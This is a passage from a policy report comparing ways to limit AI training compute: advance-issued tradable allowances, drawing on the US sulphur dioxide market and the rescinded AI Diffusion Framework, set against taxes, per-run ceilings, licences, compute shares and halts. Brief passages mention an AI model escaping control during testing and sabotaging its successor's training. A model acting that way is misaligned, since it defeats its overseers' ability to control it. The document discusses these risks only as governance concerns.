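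Doubt about whether allowances will be honoured lowers the value of data centres less than that of the allowances themselves, because chips have other uses. Suppose A is considering spending 1 billion dollars on a data centre for training in three years' time, and could still get 600 million dollars of value from it by serving customers if the authority cancelled its allowances. With a 51 percent chance that the allowances survive, A breaks even (again before interest) if the data centre is worth 1.38 billion dollars for training. If the data centre had no other use, it would have to be worth 1.95 billion. Developers with many customers can therefore tolerate an unreliable authority more easily than a newcomer that only trains models.

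### Selling sulphur dioxide allowances seven years ahead

The US sulphur dioxide programme sold allowances years before they could be used, and its history shows what became of the buyers' money. At each yearly auction from 2005 to 2013, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered 125,000 one-ton allowances for the current year and another 125,000 that buyers could not use for seven years. According to EPA's *Results of Annual SO2 Allowance Auction Announced* (2004), the early sales were meant to help companies plan their capital investment. Power companies received most of their allowances free, and they knew about these far in advance too, because Congress required the agency to publish by the end of 1992 what each generating unit would receive in 2000 and in 2010.

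But Congress promised very little about what the allowances would be worth. Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, an allowance is a "limited authorization" that "does not constitute a property right", and the United States keeps its authority to end or limit it. A power station must also follow other air pollution rules, however many allowances it holds.

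The next table gives the average winning bids, taken from EPA's records *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction*, *2012 SO2 Allowance Auction* and *2013 SO2 Allowance Auction*. The 2008 prices come from Reuters' *EPA auctions SO2 allowances for $65.8 mln*.

| Auction | Usable the same year | Usable seven years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $883.10 | $275.13 |
| 2008 | $389.91 | $136.14 |
| 2012 | $0.67 | $0.13 |
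| 2013 | $0.28 | $0.04 |

In 2006, buyers paid 34.4 million dollars in total for 125,000 allowances first usable in 2013. Morgan Stanley, JP Morgan and the trading firm Saracen Energy bought almost four-fifths of them. Detroit Edison, one of the few power companies among the buyers, paid 3.9 million dollars for 12,500. In 2013, the agency sold another 125,000 identical allowances for a total of 35,183 dollars, about a thousandth of the 2006 total.

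#### How the price collapsed

Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, trace the collapse to the 1990 law, which gave the agency no power to tighten the cap. By the late 1990s researchers had good evidence that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide harm people's health, and most observers expected that emissions would have to fall much further. President George W. Bush proposed a tighter cap in 2002, but the bill failed in a Senate committee in March 2005.

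The agency then tried to get the same result under a different part of the law. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule (CAIR) of May 2005 required power stations in much of the eastern United States to give up more allowances per ton. EPA's *Rule To Reduce Interstate Transport of Fine Particulate Matter and Ozone* (2006) gives 2010 and 2015 as the starting dates of the two phases for sulphur dioxide. An allowance of a vintage before 2010 would still cover a whole ton, but covering a ton would take two allowances of vintages 2010 to 2014, or 2.86 of vintage 2015 or later. Schmalensee and Stavins put the requirement at two additional allowances per ton, which is roughly right only for the second phase.

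CAIR therefore honoured the allowances that companies had already saved and cut the value of future ones. Saved allowances became scarcer and more valuable. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (2008), the price reached $1,583 on 3 January 2006, then fell to $465 by 21 November. Hurricanes and damaged railway tracks had helped to push it up, and the commission lists emissions below the cap among the reasons it fell. The peak is therefore weak evidence about trust in the programme.

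A discount on allowances for later years can have causes other than doubt that they will be honoured. In 2006 an allowance for 2013 cost 31 percent as much as a current one. Under CAIR, the 2013 allowance would cover only half a ton, while a saved 2006 allowance would cover a whole ton, and that difference alone would halve the price. The rest of the discount could reflect doubt, or an expectation that prices would rise more slowly than the interest rate.

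The court case gives clearer evidence. By April 2006, opponents had filed 14 petitions against the Clean Air Interstate Rule (CAIR). On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the whole rule, partly because the law requires each state to stop pollution that harms its neighbours, and trading across state lines couldn't guarantee that. The allowance price fell that day from $315 to $115. The court also held that the agency had no authority of its own to reduce what existing allowances covered, because the law reserves that power to the United States, which the court took to mean Congress.

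In December the court let CAIR stay in force while the agency wrote a replacement. EPA's *Federal Implementation Plans* (2011) set up new sulphur dioxide markets from January 2012, with limits for each state. Power stations couldn't use their old allowances in these markets. The lowest successful bid for current allowances was $36.20 in EPA's *2010 SO2 Allowance Auction*, a few months before the agency proposed the new markets. It fell to $2.00 in EPA's *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction*, before the rule was final, and to 56 cents the year after. Another court order in early 2012 temporarily kept CAIR in force, but the price didn't recover. By then power stations emitted far less than the old cap allowed, so they would have had plenty of old allowances even without the new rule.

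EPA never cancelled the allowances it had sold. Each one still permitted a ton of sulphur dioxide under the 1990 law, but other rules had become so strict that hardly anyone needed it. The auctions continued, and in EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction*, a single bidder bought all 125,000 current allowances for one cent each, and the agency offered another 125,000 for 2032.

The same could happen to compute allowances if a government promises never to cancel them but keeps the power to ban dangerous training under other laws. Developer A could then own 240 valid allowances for year 3 but have no lawful way to use them.

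The American government's decision is hard to fault. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates that the sulphur dioxide programme brings benefits of 59 to 116 billion dollars a year, more than 95 percent of them from better health. Protecting a 34 million dollar investment would not have justified refusing to cut pollution further. Schmalensee and Stavins warn that the collapse may have reduced investors' confidence in later permit markets, but they don't measure the effect. Buyers did come back, and California has sold carbon allowances three years ahead since November 2012, although its rules also deny that an allowance is property. At the first sale, only about one in seven of the advance allowances sold, at the minimum price of 10 dollars, but later sales went much better.

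### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework, the nearest thing to a compute allowance that any government has published, lasted four months. President Biden's administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) said that the administration wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails".

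The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could import advanced chips with few restrictions, while rivals, including China, could expect the United States to refuse almost every licence. Each country in between had a default quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (Mayer Brown, 2025), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota allowed roughly 50,000 H100s. At the chip speed used for A and B, those chips could perform about 63 units of training a year.

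| Who could import | How much, in H100 chips or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| A country in the middle group, from 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
| The same country after making security commitments to the United States | up to about 100,000 |
| A company with approved security, in one such country, over two years | about 320,000 |
| A small buyer, per year, without using up the country's quota | about 1,700 |

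Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the higher country quota as an increase of up to 100 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, also set up a public dashboard for the country quotas, a little like the allowance register described at the beginning.

These quotas resembled pre-issued allowances in that a government fixed amounts of computing power for several years and published them before the limits applied. But they covered chip purchases, and a buyer could then use the chips for any purpose for as long as they lasted. Nobody owned a share of a country's quota or could sell one. The United States also set the amounts without the agreement of the countries concerned.

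Most important, the quotas gave their recipients no reason to defend the rule. A country that could import 50,000 chips under the framework might have imported more without it. Similarly, A and B each lose 250 million dollars under a cap even when they get their allowances free. Nvidia opposed the rule from the start because it would have sold fewer chips. If investors had paid for tradable import rights, whoever held those rights would have lost money when the rule ended, and might have fought to keep it.

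Companies were due to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. The new administration withdrew it two days before that date, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule. The bureau needed no vote in Congress to do this and owed nobody compensation.

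No new quotas replaced them that day. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* explains that the bureau promised a replacement without saying when it would come or what it would contain. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents that the bureau issued in the meantime, on chips used to train AI models, buyers who pass chips on to forbidden users, and China's own advanced chips. Otherwise, exporters went back to applying for licences under the older rules. A developer that had planned a data centre around its 2027 quota would have had to redo its plans.

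### What kind of right an allowance is

A government could create allowances in at least four legal forms.

| Legal form | Who can cancel | Who gets paid | What a change of government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The legislature, by law | The owner, usually at market value | The new government must pay to take allowances but can still restrict training |
| Licence | The authority or the legislature, depending on the law | Nobody, unless the law provides for it | It can end the licences as easily as the law allows |
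| Contract with compensation | The government, by breaking the contract | The holder, under the terms of the contract | The contract still binds the new government, which can break it and pay |
| Treaty right | The member states together, or one state by leaving | Usually nobody | The new government can give notice and leave |

Treating allowances as property would protect developers less than it seems to. The US constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, but American courts often let the government restrict how owners use their property without paying them, especially to prevent harm. A developer could keep its allowances as property, lose permission to use the training method it needs, and receive no compensation. In China, courts can't strike down national laws, so property status would protect developers even less there.

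Germany has had to decide what it owed for cancelled production rights. In 2002 it gave each nuclear reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, and companies could transfer these amounts between reactors. A new government increased the amounts in late 2010. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the same government cancelled the increases and set a closing date for every reactor, which left some companies unable to use up even their 2002 amounts. The constitutional court ruled in 2016 that Germany could close the reactors but had to compensate companies for the unusable part of the 2002 amounts and for money they had spent in reliance on the 2010 decision. It did not have to compensate them for losing the 2010 increases. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about 2.4 billion euros. Under similar reasoning, A might recover what it had spent on a data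 centre but not the market value of allowances it had received free.

A licence is the easiest form to cancel, but how easy depends on who issued it. The authority can cancel only what the law lets it cancel, as the EPA learned in court. Changing the sulphur dioxide law required an act of Congress, while the bureau could drop the AI Diffusion Framework by itself. A government that wants holders to trust its licences should therefore set the schedule of allowances in law.

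A contract can leave a government free to change a policy but require it to pay for the losses the change causes. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising the buyers favourable accounting treatment for many years. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the banks damages for breaking its promise, even though Congress had been free to change the rules. A contract for compute allowances could set the compensation in advance, which would avoid years of argument about what the allowances would have been worth.

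A treaty right belongs to a state, so a developer has a claim only if its own government gives it one. If the United States and China agreed to reduce the year 3 cap from 400 to 200, A could not appeal to the treaty. The naval powers made a similar change in 1930, when they gave up the right to replace battleships just as they were becoming able to use it. A treaty mainly protects the states from each other, and only as long as they stay in it. It still makes a change of government less disruptive, since a notice period like the two years in the Washington Naval Treaty gives developers time to adjust.

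### Designs that ease the dilemma

The authority could promise to cancel allowances only for reasons it publishes in advance, such as a finding by independent testers that models above a certain size can help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose that 12 percentage points of the 20 percent yearly risk of cancellation have nothing to do with danger and come from, for example, a new government that dislikes the scheme. If the promise rules out cancellation for such reasons, the yearly risk falls to 8 percent, and an allowance three years ahead is worth about 78 percent of its full value instead of 51 percent.

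The objection is that nobody can list in 2027 what will turn out to be dangerous in 2031. The sulphur dioxide law shows how far off such a list can be. It was meant to protect lakes and forests from acid rain, so triggers written in 1990 would have concerned lakes, but almost all the benefit came from cleaner air for people to breathe. An authority could add a general clause about serious risks to the public, but allowance holders would then worry about how a future government might read it. Developers would also have a lot of money at stake in the tests, which would give them a reason to avoid any that might set off a trigger.

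A compensation fund would let the authority cancel allowances for any reason, as long as it paid the holders. But cancelling all 400 allowances for year 3 at 10 million dollars each would cost 4 billion dollars. If holders had to finance the fund, a fair premium for a three-year allowance would be 49 percent of its value, which is what they already lose to doubt about whether it will be honoured. Home insurers can pay claims because only a few houses burn down in a year, whereas a dangerous discovery could make every allowance worthless at once. Taxpayers would therefore have to guarantee the fund.

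Taxpayers might reasonably refuse to pay a developer whose own model caused the alarm. The rules could exclude that developer, though it would surely dispute the blame. More seriously, an authority facing a bill of 4 billion dollars may hesitate when it ought to act quickly. Refunding only the purchase price would reduce the bill. If holders paid 2 million dollars per allowance, refunding all 400 would cost 800 million, and the expected value of an allowance three years ahead would be 6.1 million dollars instead of 5.1 million. But developers that had received free allowances, whose support the authority most needs, would get nothing.

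The authority could suspend allowances instead of cancelling them, and let holders use them once the danger has passed. At 10 percent annual interest, a two-year delay reduces the value of an allowance from 100 to about 83, so the holder loses much less than under cancellation. Suspension is also an easier decision, because the authority can reverse it if the danger proves smaller than it feared.

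Suspending training in years 1 and 2 would create a problem when training resumed, because A and B could enter year 3 with all 700 units, as if they had saved everything. The authority could shrink the suspended allowances as methods improve, but an owner whose year 1 allowance then covered only a ninth of a unit would see little difference from cancellation. It could instead spread the old allowances over several later years and issue fewer new ones in each. This would keep the total the same but leave a smaller reserve for newcomers.

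A law could also let the authority suspend allowances immediately for up to six months, but let only the legislature cancel them, with a refund. Holders would lose about 5 percent from a six-month delay, so they could mostly ignore the risk from the authority. But legislatures are often slow and divided. If this one failed to decide within six months, the allowances would become usable again while the danger remained, unless the authority could extend the suspension. If it could do so as often as it liked, holders would again have to trust the authority.

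## Comparison with other ways to limit or share training compute

An authority that worries about breaking promises to allowance holders could avoid such promises by selling allowances one year at a time, taxing training compute, setting a maximum size for each training run, licensing runs one by one, requiring developers to spend fixed shares of their compute on customers and safety research, or halting large-scale training altogether. Governments could combine several of these options, most of which need the same measurements and inspections as allowances issued in advance. The options differ mainly in what they limit, how fast a government can tighten them, and who loses money when it does.

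### Allowances auctioned each year

Under this system, the authority sets the cap for year 2 near the end of year 1 and sells all 200 allowances then. In Christoph's scheme, the closest published version, auction revenue would pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. At the invented price of 10 million dollars each, the year 2 auction raises 2 billion dollars. Selling the same allowances in 2027, when traders see a one-in-five chance that the cap will take effect, would raise about 400 million dollars.

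Issuing allowances one year at a time lets the authority learn before it commits to allowances for later years. Auctions also don't allocate allowances based on past use, so developers can't get a larger share by training more before the limit starts.

On the other hand, nobody owns anything that would lose value if governments abandoned the limit. Developers also find it harder to plan. They could buy forward contracts, in which traders promise to deliver year 3 allowances at a fixed price. But these contracts would add no net support for the limit, because if it failed and allowances became worthless, the seller would gain what the buyer lost.

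### A tax on training compute

A tax charges developers for each unit of compute they use for training and lets them decide how much to use. Bornstein and Bedi list a tax on the FLOP each company uses among the possible Pigouvian taxes on AI, meaning taxes on activities that harm others. Governments could tax hardware instead. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, cites a distinction by the economists Korinek and Lockwood between taxing the stock of chips and taxing the flow of their use. Only a tax on use can treat training differently from serving customers.

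Sammet and Wale, in an entry for an AI governance hackathon, propose a specific formula. In its simplest form it is

tax = rate × number of weights × amount of training data

A tax proportional to a model's parameter count times the amount of its training data is close to a tax on FLOP, because training compute is roughly proportional to the same product. Since the formula is linear, a developer saves nothing by training on its data in several portions. In the proposal's example, the tax on a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is 1 billion dollars, or about 200 times what the training cost. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so at that rate the tax on one unit of 10^25 FLOP would exceed 30 billion dollars, which would effectively be a ban.

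Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax could start sooner than a new system of oversight, because companies already file returns and tax offices already audit them. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, an option most other bills can't rely on. The revenue could pay for AI inspectors. Faivre and Cen also warn that the taxed activity may be hard to measure and that companies may move it abroad. They see taxes as a complement to other rules.

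Zvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, objects that a modest tax delays developers only briefly because compute keeps getting cheaper. The example supports this. A unit costs about 14 million dollars in chip rent, so a tax of 10 million raises the cost by about 70 percent. If methods improve threefold a year, developers can reach the same capability at the old price after about six months. The tax rate would have to keep rising to have a lasting effect.

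A pollution tax also works best when there are many polluters and every ton does similar harm. One reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal argues that the first company to train a more capable model creates much more risk than those that follow with similar models, yet the tax charges them all equally. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that even a well-designed tax doesn't lead all developers to the right decisions, because they disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what each of them believes.

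### Weitzman's argument on prices and quantities

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should fix the price of a harmful activity and when it should fix the quantity. If the regulator knew exactly what each unit was worth to developers, the choice wouldn't matter. In year 2 of the example, when each unit is worth 10 million dollars more than in year 1, a tax of 10 million dollars per unit leads A and B to train 200 units, and a cap of 200 units leads to the same price per unit.

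Now suppose each unit turns out to be worth 5 million dollars more than the regulator expected. Under the cap, training stays at 200 units and the price rises to 15 million dollars. Under the tax, the price stays at 10 million dollars and training rises to 250 units. Which outcome is worse depends on how fast harm grows as training increases. The next table assumes that the 200th unit does 10 million dollars of harm.

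| Extra harm from each further unit, in millions | Best amount of training after the surprise | Loss under the cap, in millions | Loss under the tax, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 units | 125 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 225 units | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.3 | 212.5 units | 31 | 281 |

In general, the average advantage of the tax is

σ² × (v − h) ÷ (2 × v²)

where σ² is the variance of the surprise, v is how much less each further unit is worth to developers (0.1 million dollars for A and B together), and h is how much more harm it does. The tax is better when v is larger than h, and the cap is better when h is larger.

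Many people who worry about AI expect harm to jump at some unknown level of training. Uncertainty about the level smooths out the jump in expected harm, which undercuts the apparent case for a cap based on the enormous h at the jump. Suppose a disaster costing 2 billion dollars occurs if training in year 2 passes a level that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 150 to 350 units. Each unit in that range adds half a percentage point to the chance of disaster, or 10 million dollars of expected harm. Since every unit adds the same amount, h is zero and Weitzman's rule favours the tax.

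If the disaster would cost 2 trillion dollars, each unit in the range adds 10 billion dollars of expected harm, while the most valuable unit is worth 32 million to A. The best amount is then 150 units, the bottom of the range, and a cap can hold training there. A tax of 15 million per unit would normally do the same. But if units turn out to be worth 5 million more than expected, developers will train 200, which brings a one-in-four chance of disaster. A tax of 20 million would prevent this but would normally cut training to 100 units, which is lower than necessary. The case for a cap therefore depends on how bad the disaster would be, and not only on uncertainty about the level of training that would cause it.

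Weitzman's basic rule also assumes that surprises about the value of training are unrelated to surprises about its harm. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that a cap gains an advantage when value and harm tend to turn out higher than expected together. This is plausible for AI because a discovery that makes models more useful may also make them more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would respond to such a discovery by training more, whereas a cap would still limit the total.

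### A ceiling for each training run

A ceiling per run stops A from putting all its compute into one model, which neither a tax nor a yearly cap does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has the following limits.

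| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors approve the run in writing and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, except for authorised uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

One allowance would cover ten runs at the 10^24 limit. Several openly available models of 2025 used more compute than that limit allows for a single run. The separate rule for finished models exists because anyone can already download some of those models, and the treaty could at least prevent large improvements to them.

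In a post explaining the numbers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. As the examples of the 2-billion and 2-trillion-dollar disasters show, this conclusion follows if the disaster would be bad enough, which MIRI believes and many others dispute. MIRI says it isn't tied to its particular compute figures and expects negotiators to revisit them.

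A ceiling applies equally to everyone. Governments don't have to divide anything between A and B, and no developer owns a right that the authority would have to buy back. Measurement is also easier, because most runs are well above or well below it. But a ceiling doesn't limit total training compute. With enough chips, A could train 1,000 models of 10^24 FLOP each and learn from each one.

The cap also becomes less effective as training methods improve, so it would have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and that there would be no acceptable way to monitor them. They therefore want to ban research that would make general AI training more efficient. This is the most intrusive part of the draft, and they say they aren't happy about it.

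### Case-by-case licences

With licences, the regulator reviews what a developer plans to do as well as how much compute it will use. The MIRI draft's rules for mid-sized runs are a detailed example. Before a run begins, the developer's government submits the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. If monitoring later reveals worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body can pause the run or every run of that type.

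Another version of the draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, treats an application as approved if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, although governments can appeal against excessive delays. An overworked regulator makes developers wait if approval has to be explicit, but if silence is enough, a dangerous run may go ahead because nobody had time to read the application.

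The best argument for licences is that two runs of the same size can carry very different risks, which no cap or tax on compute accounts for. A licensing body could allow a 30-unit run with strong safeguards and refuse a 10-unit run on dangerous biological data. But it has to decide before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Guerreiro and colleagues would make the main decision later. The regulator would first choose between immediate release and a period of testing, then use the test results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it. This gives the regulator better evidence, but the decision comes too late if the model is dangerous before release, for example because someone steals it or it escapes control during testing.

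Licences limit total training only if the regulator keeps a running total and refuses runs that would push it over the limit, even when those runs are safe individually. They also leave a lot to officials' judgment, which developers can influence by lobbying and governments can abuse.

### Required shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for the United States would restrict how a company divides its compute, not how much it has. For example, at least 70 percent would have to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent would have to go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

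The project's proposal would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, because regulators probably could not tell it from capability research. A company that secretly used compute set aside for safety to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. The share of compute set aside for safety would start at around 5 percent and rise once the rules seemed to work. To close a loophole, companies would agree not to buy data generated by outside AI systems or train on their customers' data.

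Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check all this. The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' internal models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

As an alternative to compute shares, the project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only once nine months have passed since it finished training. The rule would have little effect while progress was slow but a large one if AI systems began improving each other quickly. It would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities counted as AI research.

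The project considers a ceiling on risk the best option in principle and the hardest to run well. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an irreversible catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total chance of a catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The project calls this threshold enormously high in one sense, but in its example the risk with no limit is 75 percent. A risk ceiling, unlike a limit on compute, would reward companies for using safer but less efficient methods. It would also depend on assessors' opinions. Companies would press assessors to change those opinions, and a hostile government could use them against a company it disliked.

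Compute shares let companies keep earning money from their chips while research slows down, which may make them the easiest of these limits for the industry to accept. Their weakness is that a fixed share, such as 5 percent, allows more compute as the stock of chips grows.

### Gan's model of where safety compute should come from

If companies have to do more safety research, they can take the compute from customers or from capability research. Gan models this choice for one AI company during the takeoff period described earlier. At first the company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and without regulation the company reaches the end of the period in 18 months.

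Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator chooses the shares of compute that minimise the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. In the next table, all the extra compute for safety research is taken from serving customers.

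| Policy | Safety share | Customers' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 percent | 45 percent | 75 percent |
| More safety research throughout | 14.8 percent | 35.2 percent | 57.7 percent |
| Most of the extra research early on, in two stages | 25.8, then 5 percent | 24.2, then 45 percent | 52.1 percent |
| The same idea in twelve stages | From over a third down to 5 percent | The rest | 51.0 percent |

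Early safety research is more valuable because its results reduce risk for longer. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then. If the chance of catastrophe without regulation is 25 percent, the twelve-stage policy lowers it to about 14 percent.

Slowing capability research would also give safety researchers more time, but it would delay the day when the company finishes that research and can use the freed chips for customers. Gan finds that taking compute from customers causes a smaller loss of services than taking it from capability research if customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the company's compute after that day. Otherwise, some compute should come from capability research too, though at this limit on lost services that would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point under the twelve-stage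 policy. Taking compute from capability research also causes the smaller loss if that research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute. One developer's 2026 accounts, mentioned earlier, suggest that it may already have that much.

Like Gan's figures for racing companies, these results depend on the model's assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger. The model again starts from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk. It also uses the project's judgment that a good safety regime could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a one-year pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. The conclusion about who should pay reverses under plausible changes in how much customers value additional service.

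The model also gives a rough idea of what the AI Futures Project's shares would do. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the length of the takeoff period is

months = 12 × log2(1 + 1.83 ÷ √(research share ÷ 0.5))

Cutting the research share from 50 percent to 25 percent lengthens the period from 18 months to 22. Cutting it to 5 percent removes nine-tenths of the compute for capability research but less than doubles the period, to about 33 months, mainly because the company keeps adding chips. The period is about 28 months if the required safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent would, as the AI Futures Project assumes.

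### A full halt

The simplest halt is the AI Futures Project's rule that companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. The project believes the US government could order this with essentially no preparation, though companies could still find more efficient ways to run their models.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to build a "Compute Pause Button" in advance. It would combine a register of chips, limits on chip production, and hardware that blocks training runs above a set size. They acknowledge that the hardware changes aren't ready.

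A halt makes sense when nobody can say what size of training run is safe. Inspectors don't have to tell 30 units from 39, and governments don't have to divide up any compute. But a halt gives up the value of training, which for 200 units in year 2 would be about 4 billion dollars to A and B after the cost of chips, plus any benefits the models would have had for other people.

A country that halts alone also keeps its lead for only a limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, while Scher and colleagues put it at around six months. A halt between rival states would be harder to start quickly, because without preparation each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time to convince the other that it had stopped.

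### If a model proves dangerous in year 2

Halfway through year 2, A has used 60 units and B has used 40. Evaluators then discover that the model A trained with its 60 units can help someone build a biological weapon. Limits on training don't affect a model that already exists, so the authority needs separate powers to withdraw the model and secure its weights. Required shares could make matters worse, because A must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and might serve them with this model.

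The authority can still stop A, B or anyone else from training another one.

| Instrument | What the regulator can do | How soon | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance issue | Suspend or cancel 100 allowances for year 2 and 400 for year 3 | Days if the law already permits it, otherwise months or years | Holders, or taxpayers if the law promises compensation |
| Yearly auctions | Suspend the 100 unused allowances and sell none for year 3 | The same for year 2, no delay for year 3 | Holders in year 2; in year 3, developers who can't train and the state, which loses revenue |
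| Tax | Raise the rate from 10 million dollars to more than 20 million | As long as a new tax law takes | Developers, and the state through lost revenue |
| Ceiling per run | Lower the ceiling to well below 60 units | At once, under emergency powers like those in the MIRI draft | Developers that planned larger runs |
| Licences | Refuse new runs and pause current ones | Days | Applicants |
| Required shares | Raise the customers' share to 100 percent | Days or weeks if auditors are already in place | Developers, though they keep their income from customers |
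| Full halt | Keep the halt in force | No delay | Developers and users, from the day the halt began |

Stopping all large runs for the rest of the year deprives A and B of 100 units worth 1.5 billion dollars to them, whichever instrument the authority uses. If it issued allowances in advance, the authority also has to deal with claims from the owners of 400 allowances for year 3, which have a market value of 4 billion dollars and wouldn't exist yet under yearly auctions.

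The tax is the least suitable instrument here. A rate above 20 million dollars would stop A and B only because one more unit is worth 20 million dollars to each of them. A real regulator wouldn't know that figure, so it would need a ban as well.

A lower ceiling is much less disruptive than stopping all training, because A and B could continue with smaller runs. It only helps if the model was dangerous because of its size. If the training data made it dangerous, B could build a similar model with far fewer than 60 units, and licences would be the better protection. Under the MIRI draft, A's model would have used 600 times the 10^24 limit, so it could exist only if A had cheated or trained it before the treaty.

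### If methods become ten times as efficient in year 2

Suppose instead that a discovery at the start of year 2 lets developers do with one unit what used to take ten. The year's 200 units now do the work of 2,000, so the authority would have to cut training to 20 units to get the result it had planned.

The authority first has to notice the change. A and B would still declare the same number of units, so neither the allowance register nor the tax returns would show it. A licensing body that reads training code might see the new method before anyone used it in a large run, and auditors inside the companies would probably see it soon afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models broadly and lowering the permitted compute whenever one reaches a given score with less compute than before. Such tests could warn an authority under any of these systems.

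| Instrument | What would restore the original plan | How soon | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance issue | Withdraw 180 of the 200 allowances for year 2 and 360 of the 400 for year 3, or shrink them all by nine-tenths | At once if a published formula provides for it, otherwise as long as a purchase or a new law takes | Holders under a formula; taxpayers, by at least 5.4 billion dollars, if the state buys allowances back |
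| Yearly auctions | Sell 40 allowances for year 3 instead of 400 | A year late, or about three months late with quarterly auctions | Bidders, through higher prices |
| Tax | Raise the rate from 10 million dollars to 28 million | As long as a new tax law takes | Developers |
| Ceiling per run | Lower the ceiling tenfold | At once for 30 days in the MIRI draft, then only if both powers agree | Developers that planned the largest runs |
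| Licences | Refuse the new method or allow it only in smaller runs | With the next application | Applicants |
| Required shares | Cut the share left for capability research from 5 percent to 0.5 percent | At the next adjustment | Developers |
| Full halt | Search for smaller hidden sites | Months or years | Taxpayers, who pay for the inspectors |

The tax figure assumes that better methods don't change the value of one more unit, as in the logarithmic formula used earlier for A. A regulator that multiplied the rate by ten, to 100 million dollars, would end large-scale training.

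Under the MIRI draft, the limits can change quickly because the director-general may change them alone when waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States or China can block approval. Lowering the ceiling would also leave a gap in the monitoring. The draft allows groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside inspected sites because such a group needs about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. After a discovery that made training ten times more efficient, the group could do equivalent work in about 73 days, so the treaty would have to cover much smaller groups too. The draft's list of approved methods gives some protection, since inspectors would reject the new method in any run they examined, but they wouldn't examine runs on these uninspected chips.

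Required shares become too coarse when the share left for capability research is very small. If A and B together have enough chips for 1,000 units (an invented total), a cut to 0.5 percent leaves them 5 units for capability research. A 1 percent error in measuring the 700 units that serve customers would be 7 units, which is more than those 5.

A halt keeps declared sites under control, but it becomes easier to break. The hidden site with 10,000 chips from the discussion of inspections could perform about 13 units of training a year, which would now be equivalent to 130 units.

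### The seven instruments side by side

The strongest argument for issuing allowances in advance is still that, of the seven instruments, only this one lets people buy something in 2027 that pays off only if the limit takes effect. The drawback, which both tests show, is that the authority has more claims to settle when it changes course, unless the allowances' original terms let it suspend or shrink them.

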